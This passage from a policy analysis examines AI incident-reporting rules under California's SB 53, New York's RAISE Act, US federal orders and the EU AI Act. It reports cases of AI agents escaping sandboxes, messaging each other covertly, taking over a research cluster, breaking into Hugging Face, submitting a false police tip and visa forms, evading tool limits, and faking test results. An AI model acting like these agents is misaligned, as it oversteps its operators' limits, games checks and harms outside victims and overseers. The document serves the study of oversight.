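At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 wasn't meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. These statements are the best available evidence of how California applies the law, but Snow spoke 16 days before the public learned about the faked logs, and no court has ruled on the question. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and Attorney General Rob Bonta has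 announced an investigation into the hack.

If California's law had applied, OpenAI's public statement would have come before the reporting deadline. The company connected its agents to the breach on 20 July, which would have made the deadline 4 August, and it went public on 21 July. A spokesperson also told Bloomberg that OpenAI had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. Requiring the company to report the breach would therefore have gained the state very little time, but requiring it to report the escapes in May could have gained several weeks.

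### Would a fine make a developer speak up?

In the first section's example, p × F (the chance of getting caught times the penalty) had to exceed $4 million, so a single fine of $1 million, the maximum under SB 53, was too small. One cover-up could involve several violations, since the law also punishes misleading statements about catastrophic risk and failures to follow the company's own safety framework, but three maximum fines would still total only $3 million.

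Uncertainty about what counts as an incident weakens the penalty further. If q is the chance that a court agrees the incident was reportable, the expected fine is

p × q × F.

With a 10% chance of getting caught, the invented 20% from above and a $1 million fine, this comes to $20,000.

Lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million while amending SB 53. With the original figure and a clear trigger, the fine in this example would have been large enough if the authorities caught more than 40% of silent developers. New York allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is better but still small. Both states require every frontier developer to report but can fine only the large ones.

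Outsiders also can't easily tell how likely the authorities are to act. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, an accusation OpenAI disputes. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation.

OpenAI must have had a reason other than the fine to disclose the breach, most obviously that Hugging Face had already announced it and told law enforcement. If investigators had later traced the attack to OpenAI, the company would have had to explain both the hack and its silence, probably to a court and certainly to its customers. Disclosing the breach let it describe the events in its own words, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised its cooperation. The attorney general still investigated the company, which may discourage other developers from coming forward.

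A developer that doesn't report an incident may also find that an employee does. SB 53 protects staff who tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and lawmakers removed contractors from the bill. An engineer who noticed agents leaving each other messages in May might not have known whether this was dangerous enough to qualify. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

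These pressures are much weaker when an incident has no outside victim. OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet without permission on 26 May, and the public found out three months later. The public would probably never have heard about it if the agents had stayed away from other companies' systems. The German website case shows that even having a victim doesn't guarantee prompt disclosure.

### Reporting an escape before anyone is hurt

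The breach led to calls for broader laws. On 3 August, Delangue called for governments to make AI companies disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI had opposed the state's first attempt at an AI safety law and didn't support SB 53 until after the governor had signed it.

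This request came only ten days before California's legislative session ended, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), and Mission Local was still describing SB 53's original triggers in September. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer, but not of its definition of a critical safety incident. New York's regulator can write rules under the RAISE Act, so it may be able to clarify that law's trigger without waiting for legislators.

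On 4 September, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also urged AI companies to set up a voluntary industry-wide safety pact. He made the appeal with Alex Bores, who introduced the RAISE Act, and an Illinois lawmaker, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports.

OpenAI's proposal would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It may not have covered the earlier warnings, because it focuses on damage to other organisations. From 13 to 19 July, agents gained access to OpenAI's own network and took full control of a research cluster. A developer could argue that this put no third party's information at risk.

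Arnold and Llerena want to go further and have developers report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. They would also cover unexpected events, signs of advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. They argue that because reports under these laws are so short, legislators can require them for a wide range of events and keep the narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures.

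A reasonable objection is that officials would be flooded with trivial reports, because models misbehave all the time. Arnold and Llerena themselves cite METR's finding that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests. In one case, a model told to update a web app produced a screenshot of a fake version instead. "Unexpected" is also a poor legal test. A sandbox escape was surprising in July, but by September four companies had admitted to similar incidents, so a developer could have argued that another one was expected.

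A better trigger would depend on facts that engineers can check. For example, a developer might have to report when a model:

- reaches the internet from an environment that should have no access to it;
- obtains administrator rights that nobody gave it;
- enters a system belonging to someone else;
- copies its own weights, or another model's, to an unauthorised place.

None of these requires anyone to decide what the model intended. A fake screenshot wouldn't count, but the events of 26 May and 26 June would. Developers would also have to report related events as one incident. Otherwise, the attack on Hugging Face could have generated 700 reports, one for each agent that took part. With those limits, a state agency should be able to handle the reports, since only a few companies train frontier models.

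An early report might have helped prevent the breach. If OpenAI had reported the late-May activity within 15 days, California would have heard about it around mid-June, almost a month before the agents reached Hugging Face. The Office of Emergency Services might not have known what to do with the report. Even inside OpenAI, the people who saw the first signs and the people who ran the July response understood the situation differently. But writing the report would have forced somebody at the company to ask how an agent had got onto the internet and whether others were doing the same. This may be the best argument for reporting near-misses, and it doesn't depend on the state having any technical skill.

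#### Regular reports on unreleased models

Less serious events could go into periodic reports, which Arnold and Llerena favour because they let staff concentrate on fixing a problem before writing it up. They also cite evaluators such as METR, who argue that a regular schedule removes the pressure to rush an assessment just before a release.

The states' quarterly summaries are a start, but they arrive too slowly to replace incident reports. The first steps against Hugging Face came 45 days after the first unauthorised internet access, or half a reporting period. Quarterly summaries are better suited to showing trends. During its investigation, OpenAI found that severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents had become more common over the course of one training run. A regulator that saw the same trend at three companies would know that it was not limited to one of them, which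 no company could tell from its own data.

#### Power to investigate

Arnold and Llerena also want governments to have investigative powers, because nobody can write a form in advance that includes all the right questions about a new kind of accident. They list what outsiders wanted to know in July: how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether there had been earlier warnings, how long the company took to notice, and what it would change before it restarted testing.

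OpenAI voluntarily answered many of these questions in August. It admitted to the earlier warnings, gave dates and published passages of its agents' reasoning. The public learned far more from this than SB 53 would have required OpenAI to tell the state, which is a success for voluntary disclosure. But OpenAI also decided what the independent investigators could examine, and it excluded its own response. A public investigator with legal powers wouldn't have had to accept that limit.

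Regular audits might help as well. Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong, but he later told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

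Illinois will require audits from 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer and must get access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the part of the law on safety frameworks, risk summaries and published reports. The duty to report incidents is in a different part, so an auditor might come across an unreported escape only while checking how the developer carries out its own incident response plan.

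#### The danger of rewarding ignorance

Polinsky and Shavell argue that mandatory disclosure can discourage companies from investigating their own products, and their argument applies strongly to these laws. Large developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. A company's safety framework must explain how it assesses such risks, and California can fine the company for ignoring the framework. But Gluck notes that neither the California nor the New York law explicitly requires any particular test. A company can therefore write a framework that commits it to very little and still follow it.

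Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements for the assessments, so that a company couldn't avoid a duty to report by doing them badly. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some of their findings, so that those that look hardest for problems don't suffer for finding them. The minimum requirements are more important, because they would apply to careful and careless developers alike, and anonymity would offer little protection in such a small industry.

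The same problem affects incident reports, because California's 15-day reporting period begins when a developer discovers an incident. OpenAI has software that reads its models' reasoning and flags suspicious behaviour, but it wasn't running it on the tests that led to the breach. The company says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Under SB 53, a developer that leaves such a monitor switched off may never discover an incident and so never have to report one. OpenAI has asked for the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing. This requirement would remove the advantage of leaving monitors off, and California could adopt it even if lawmakers can't agree on a new definition of an incident.

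## US federal demands for AI safety information, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, two US presidents have demanded safety information from AI developers without a law written for that purpose. Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to require reports, and Donald Trump cancelled the requirement on his first day back in office. Trump's administration then relied on voluntary arrangements until October 2026, when it declared that reporting AI incidents was "not optional" but did not state the consequences for companies that failed to report them.

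### Reports under the Defense Production Act

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order instructs federal agencies and can bind private companies only if the president already has the legal power to do so. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Section 705 of the Act lets the government demand information from companies for national defence, and the Commerce Department had long used it to survey manufacturers.

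The order covered companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or intended to. This meant, roughly, a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security. Three computing thresholds applied until the Commerce Department set its own:

| Activity | Threshold for reporting |
|---|---|
| Training a general-purpose model | More than 10²⁶ computing operations |
| Training a model mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ computing operations |
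| Owning or building a computing cluster | 10²⁰ operations per second at full speed, with fast links between the machines |

In 2023 no known model had reached the first threshold. Outsiders estimated that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had used about a fifth as much computation. California later put the same figure into SB 53. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because even a fairly small model trained on genetic sequences might help someone design a dangerous virus. A cluster at the third threshold could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at full speed, or in about a month at a more realistic 40% of full speed.

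Developers owed the Commerce Department three kinds of information:

- what they were training or planned to train, and how they protected that work from spies and hackers;
- who held the model's weights, and how securely;
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully, and what the company had done about the results.

Anyone with a large enough cluster also had to report where it was and how much computing power it had.

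This demand was broader than most later rules because it applied before a model was finished, whether or not the company meant to release it. The cluster reports also addressed part of the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, because officials would have learned from them which companies had the hardware to train a frontier model and were therefore worth asking.

The order required companies to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, hacking or self-replication, but it didn't require them to run those tests. It also didn't require a report for an accident by itself. If an agent had escaped from a test, the developer would have had to report the escape only if it counted as a test result.

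#### What the government collected

In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Act to compel developers to report information, especially their safety test results. The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey that year. The public never learned which companies answered, what they reported or whether any official acted on it, partly because the Act restricts publishing information that companies submit in confidence. The president can lift this restriction only by finding that secrecy would harm national defence. The restriction strongly protects trade secrets, but it left nobody outside the government able to judge whether the reports were useful.

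A company that wilfully refused to answer the survey risked a fine of up to $10,000, and the people responsible risked up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the threat of prison would deter most executives from refusing.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version. Every quarter, a company above a threshold would tell the bureau about any large training run or cluster under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to qualify and estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, a small burden for businesses spending billions of dollars on computing.

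Critics had a better argument that Congress had passed the Act to secure military supplies, and that it gave the president no power to supervise commercial software the military hadn't ordered. Supporters could reply that section 705 is about information and that the order didn't let anyone block a model. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before any court had settled the question, and the quarterly rule never took effect. His White House called Biden's requirements unnecessarily burdensome. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the White House replaced many of Biden's AI orders with ones meant to speed up development.

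The requirement had lasted less than 15 months. Demands made by executive order are vulnerable because a later president can revoke them, but they can take effect faster than statutes. Biden's order had companies reporting within months, while CIRCIA still hasn't produced any required reports.

### Access before release

In his order of 2 June 2026, Trump asked developers for access to models instead of reports about them. Developers could voluntarily let the government examine a new model up to 30 days before its wider release.

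Thirty days of access is long enough to find serious problems, but that was the maximum, and developers could offer none without breaking any rule. The arrangement also did not cover models that developers kept for internal use, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

Ten days later the administration used a much stronger power on one company. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that it had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos model and directed the company to limit access to Mythos and its consumer version, Fable 5, to US citizens. Anthropic's own foreign employees would also have lost access. One unnamed source said that part of the reason was a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Such orders are binding, and violating export-control law can bring a prison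 sentence of up to 20 years.

The administration was also preparing a broader framework for overseeing the most powerful models. According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), the framework had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that a model causes before its release. The White House planned to keep the framework secret, and the few companies it had consulted were largely working from memory. Companies can't reliably follow rules they have to remember, and the public can't tell when they break secret ones, though secrecy may be reasonable for details that would help an attacker.

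### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign. The same day, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, so federal documents now use "SI agent" instead of "AI agent".

IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking, and an internal team would check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor would then assess the safeguards, and an independent board committee would receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

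Under this design, bad news reaches the board, but none of the four layers requires companies to tell the government, other developers or the victims of an incident. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* adds that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments. Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Trump wasn't serious about the risks of AI.

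The accord could still make concealment harder. Once an auditor has told a board committee in writing about an escaped agent, the company can't later claim its leaders didn't know, and shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore a serious warning. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described the accord as voluntary, but the accord's text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". As it stands, a company could set up all four layers, discover a serious incident and keep it secret without violating the accord.

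### Twenty visa applications and a false police tip

Anthropic had discovered such an incident the day before the signing. On 18 July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched "the description" near the street named on the page, though the page didn't describe a suspect. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but hadn't forbidden it to submit forms. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic thought the model was producing sample content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

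Another Anthropic model had applied for US visas. A State Department official said it submitted one application in May and 19 in August through the department's public online form (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The department processed none of them, and the model didn't hack any of the department's systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which the company published on 9 October, grouped these and other cases into four categories:

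- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

In one case, Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server's code and used the flaw to finish its calculations on the server. In another, an unreleased model filled in a real government form after losing the practice copy it was supposed to use. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

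Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the break-ins it disclosed in July and September. This seems right for the tip, since the police system marked it as spam and no homicide detective saw it. But Anthropic was lucky, because it didn't control the spam filter.

The company didn't name most of the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Neither reason involves trade secrets. A victim's wish for privacy justifies leaving its name out of a public report, but it doesn't justify a developer hiding the incident from the victim or from a government that can protect the details.

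#### When did the delay happen?

The Philadelphia police published three dates that are often confused: when the incident happened, when the developer noticed it and when the developer told the victim. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* confirms the third date, and The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* gives all three.

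| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The model submits the tip | 18 July | |
| Anthropic discovers it | 28 September | 72 |
| Anthropic tells the police | 7 October | 9 |
| Anthropic publishes its report | 9 October | 2 |

The police called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Detection accounted for almost nine-tenths of the 81 days before they heard from Anthropic, and a reporting deadline that starts at discovery can't shorten that part. Anthropic would have met California's 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents and missed New York's 72-hour deadline by six days, but the tip was far too minor to count as a critical safety incident in either state.

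Nine days is still a long time to wait before telling the police that a murder tip is false. Anthropic may have wanted to check its logs for similar cases first, which would be sensible for a public report. But a short warning on the first day would have been enough for the police to discard the tip.

News of the visa applications took longer to reach the victim, the State Department. Anthropic told the department on 8 October, at least 38 days after the last of the August applications and more than four months after the one in May. Most of the delay was again because Anthropic did not discover the government cases until late September, so rules about monitoring would have helped more here than rules about reporting.

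### "Not optional"

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, responded for the government. In a statement on 9 October, it said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It said that "this notification and remediation process is not optional" and warned that it would not tolerate late notification. The task force's co-chairs include Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and Trump's AI czar, dealt with Anthropic alongside the task force's officials.

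In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) called this a rare effort by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI firms. Curi and colleagues noted that the statement didn't explain how the government would enforce it or what the penalties would be.

The statement, which Axios published in full, doesn't cite a statute, but it mentions a memorandum of understanding that the force had secured with the leading developers. If the memorandum is the accord, the companies had promised audits and board committees but had said nothing about reporting incidents. If it is another document, a company's duty would depend on wording that the statement doesn't quote, and a memorandum of understanding is often not a binding contract.

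Existing laws don't fit the statement well. The Defense Production Act might support a demand for information, as it did in 2023, but the force didn't invoke it. CIRCIA hadn't taken effect, and 20 unprocessed visa forms would have been well below its threshold. The force called the activity "unauthorized and fraudulent", but fraud and hacking laws generally require someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally, which is hard to prove when software submits a form unasked. Those laws also generally don't punish a company merely for failing to disclose the act afterwards.

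The government probably couldn't fine a company just for ignoring the statement, but it has other ways to pressure companies to respond. It buys a lot of software, it can restrict exports, and the Federal Trade Commission can demand documents under its own statute. The export controls in June gave developers good reason to take the statement seriously.

This pressure affects developers unevenly. In the first section's example, a developer reports only if p × F, the expected cost of staying silent, exceeds $4 million. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, a company that would lose $60 million in federal contracts faces an expected loss of $6 million and reports, while one that would lose $10 million faces an expected loss of $1 million and stays silent. A company with less government business can therefore more easily ignore the same demand, and officials may already know less about such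 a company.

This kind of pressure is also unpredictable. The statement doesn't define "incident", so a cautious company might report every odd action by an agent while a bolder one might report only disasters. A company also can't know whether the government will respond with a phone call or an export ban. A statute would at least limit the punishment and let the company appeal to a court.

The statement offered no protection to a company that did report, though other federal law offers some. The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential business information from public requests, and an official who discloses a trade secret without legal authority commits a crime. Neither law stops a regulator from using a report against the company that wrote it. The force also wanted "full transparency" to the public and made no exception for commercial secrets, which goes further than the Seoul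 commitments or the state laws.

Anthropic had contacted the government itself, and it was the only company the statement criticised by name. Officials had a fair complaint about the delay, but other developers could conclude that companies that report first will be blamed. The force did nothing to counter that impression, for example by promising to treat early reports more leniently.

#### Letters from Congress

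On 10 August, a group of members of Congress wrote to Anthropic about its earlier security incidents, in a letter published by Rep. Casar's office. They also raised a case that British government testers had revealed, in which an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into an open-source project. The agent created fake online profiles to pressure the project's maintainer.

Anthropic replied, but according to a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office, it had not addressed whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, a security firm involved in the tests, had noticed unusual activity before 23 July. The members also asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and who was responsible for reading them. The answers would show whether the activity was detected late or reported late, but they are awkward for a company to give while it faces possible lawsuits.

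Individual members of Congress can't issue subpoenas, as committees can, so the members asked the question again. They also compared Anthropic with OpenAI, which had published its full technical report on 26 August and put its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards. Such comparisons may be the best tool for someone who can't compel an answer, but they work only if at least one rival has been open.

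### A definition of a control incident

On 16 October, a week after the force declared that reporting wasn't optional, NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance that made it voluntary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, the ninth of which is "Notify Government".

The guidance has no legal force, but it supplies the definition that the statement lacked. A control incident happens when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures its operator has imposed. A control near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a computer system is the target in an ordinary cybersecurity incident,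 while the AI system is the source of the problem in a control incident.

This trigger is better than the states' in one important way, because it can apply even if nobody is hurt and nobody proves that the model deceived its developer. An agent's unauthorised payment or contact with an outsider can qualify. The false police tip probably would too, because the definition includes implicit limits. Haiku's instructions didn't forbid submitting forms, but its operator surely didn't want it to invent evidence in a murder case. A company could still argue that one tip in a spam folder wasn't "significant", but it could then report the event under the near-miss category.

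The word "uninstructed" excludes many cases from the definition. If a hacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agent counts as instructed under the guidance because an adversary directed it, though the attack may count as a cybersecurity incident. The definition also excludes a test result showing that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, if the model was doing what the testers asked. Biden's order required that information, and the guidance doesn't replace that requirement.

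The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the reporting stage. Under these practices, organisations should first meet their existing legal duties, such as reporting cyberattacks to CISA. They should then voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses with the AI centres at NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA) and, where appropriate, tell the public as early as feasible.

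Neither the NIST centre nor the NSA regulates AI developers, which should make companies more willing to talk to them. But guidance can't grant immunity, and both bodies belong to the same executive branch as the force that promised not to tolerate delays. A company's lawyers will ask whether a report to either body will reach the force. The guidance would be more persuasive if Congress had limited how officials could use the reports, as it did for cyber threat information in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

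Some of the less noticed practices may speed up reporting more than the ninth. Operators should set clear boundaries for each agent, plant decoys that reveal when an agent has strayed, preserve model weights and test environments for investigators, and set up ways for outsiders to contact the operator. Decoys inside a test environment might not have caught the police tip, but better monitoring of what agents sent to real websites might have cut the 72 days considerably.

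Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Its eighth practice is to coordinate with affected parties, but the agencies wrote the document mainly for the organisations that run the agents. An organisation in Philadelphia's position can't make any of them follow it, and may not even know that it is a victim. The police had the false tip in their system for 81 days and had no way to tell that a machine had written it.

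### A temporary limit on liability

If threats alone won't produce candid reports, the government can reduce the risk of reporting candidly. A proposal of 12 November, first reported by Semafor and Bloomberg, would limit liability for 12 months.

In the first section's example, the developer would report without any threat if a limit on liability cut the cost of reporting from $5 million to below $1 million.

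This works only if a company must report to get the protection. A limit that also covers companies that don't report reduces their liability too, and it takes compensation away from people harmed by an incident without giving the government any information. The protection for pilots avoids this problem because pilots must file promptly to get it and lose it if there is an accident.

The 12-month term creates another difficulty because lawsuits often begin more than a year after the event. A limit that permanently covers incidents from a particular 12-month period can change what a company decides to write down, but one that only delays lawsuits for 12 months can't do much, since the report will still exist when the period ends. One advantage of a short trial is that Congress could compare the number and quality of reports before and during it, and let the protection lapse if companies gave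 little in return.

The executive branch can decide not to bring its own cases, but it can't by itself stop someone from suing under state law. A limit that covers private lawsuits would therefore need legislation from Congress.

### Bills that would put a statute behind the demand

A federal reporting law has to specify what triggers a report, who receives it, how soon it is due and what happens to a company that doesn't send one. The 9 October statement specified none of these. The proposals now in Washington differ most visibly on the consequences for not reporting.

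The FRONTIER Act would grant the strongest power. CFO Dive reports that the Commerce Department could suspend or restrict the development or deployment of an advanced model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, wrote that "we can't run AI safety on the honor system" and called for hearings after the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic.

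A suspension would hurt a frontier developer far more than a $1 million fine. It would also let officials act before a disaster, whereas the state reporting laws mostly apply after harm has happened. But the threshold for suspension is very high. A false police tip and 20 visa forms fall far short of it, and the government would struggle to show that even the attack on Hugging Face presented an imminent catastrophe. The power to suspend therefore can't replace a duty to report smaller incidents.

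It could even discourage reporting, because a developer that tells the Commerce Department about an alarming test result would be giving the department the evidence it needs to halt the product. In aviation, NASA receives the reports and the FAA imposes the penalties. A law could copy this by sending early warnings to a body such as the NIST centre, but that centre is part of the Commerce Department and would need firm limits on what it could share with the officials who decide on suspensions.

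Critics can also object to letting one department stop a company's product on its own written finding. The June export controls show how quickly the executive branch can act against a single developer, and a future administration might use the power to punish a company it disliked. Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, addresses this concern. The Next Web reported that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

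A court would give companies a fair hearing, but the government would have to persuade the court with evidence that the developer mostly holds. Without a strong duty to disclose, officials would go to court knowing only what the company had chosen to tell them, so that duty is even more important under Anthropic's approach than under the FRONTIER Act.

Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. They could point out that the draft wouldn't require outside evaluators to have a licence, so a company might choose a friendly one. The draft would also override some state laws. One federal rule would be simpler for companies than three state ones, but if it displaced the state reporting laws without an equally strong replacement, the government would learn less than it does now. Anthropic called this part "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.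 Like any developer that helps write its own rules, Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, so the exact wording deserves a close reading.

Other proposals before Congress include the AI Incident Reporting Act and the American AI Security Act, but the midterm elections on 3 November left little time for any of them. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced in the next one. Senators are spending much of the remaining time on the government funding package. Unless that package includes one of the bills, developers will enter 2027 facing a federal demand to report incidents immediately, without a federal statute that defines an AI incident or sets a penalty for hiding one.

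## The European Union's AI Act: documents and incident reports owed to a regulator

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the kind of statute that Congress is still debating. It sets out what information AI developers must give a regulator, when they must give it, and the penalties they can face for refusing or giving a false answer. The regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, so it applies to OpenAI in San Francisco as well as to Mistral AI in Paris.

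The duties for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until a year later. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The amendments did not change the dates for general-purpose models. Developers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

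### From the computing threshold to release

Suppose an American developer plans to train a model for European customers using 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", meaning that it's capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws.

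The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice can be due while the model is still in training, months before release. The developer may argue that its model is less dangerous than models above the threshold are presumed to be, but it must still send the notice.

By the time the model goes on sale, the developer needs four things:

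- technical documentation covering the model's design, training methods, data sources, computing use and test results, which the AI Office can request at any time;
- instructions and technical information for companies that build products on the model;
- a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- a public summary of the content it used for training.

Because this model carries systemic risk, Article 55 of the Act also requires its developer to test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

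The main gap is models used only inside the company that develops them. The Act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the market, and a model used purely for a company's own internal work generally doesn't count as placed on the market unless it's essential to a product for others or affects people's rights. A developer that kept its best model to itself might not owe the AI Office any documents or incident reports about it.

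### The Code of Practice

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. It provides deadlines in days for incident reports and an outline for risk assessments, which the Act does not. The Code is voluntary and has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to send the AI Office a model report by the day of release. The report contains:

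- a description of the model, how the developer trained it and how it tends to behave;
- the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- the results of its tests, with random samples of the inputs and outputs, and the safeguards it has added;
- reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there are none;
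- any developments that have changed the overall risk, such as a new training technique.

The developer can't redact the AI Office's copy unless a national security law requires it to. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if it sends a shorter version first and the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith.

This is much more useful to a regulator than the Act's technical documentation, which the developer may keep to itself until an official asks for it. The second item on the list is especially valuable. If a developer writes that its model is safe because it can't yet plan a cyberattack without help, officials know which later test result should make the developer reconsider.

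#### Deadlines for incidents

The Code sets four deadlines for a first report, which run from the day the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement.

| What the model led to, or probably led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
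| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If it learned on 1 March that its agent had broken into another company's systems, it would owe the first report by 6 March. If it resolved the incident on 10 April, the final report would be due by 9 June.

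Developers have more time to report a death than a stolen model. This is probably because other infrastructure operators can use a quick warning to protect themselves, whereas it can take days to work out whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide.

Unlike the American state laws, the second row covers thefts of model weights even if nobody gets hurt. But that row comes from the Code, and the Act's own definition of a serious incident lists only the harms in the other three rows. A company that hadn't signed the Code could therefore argue that it didn't have to report a theft of weights until the theft led to one of those harms.

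Near-misses don't trigger a report under either document, although a signatory reporting a serious incident should mention any related near-misses it has found. The deadlines start only when a developer becomes aware of an incident, so they wouldn't have sped up the discovery of the false police tip in Philadelphia.

#### Who signed, and what the others must do

Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act requires.

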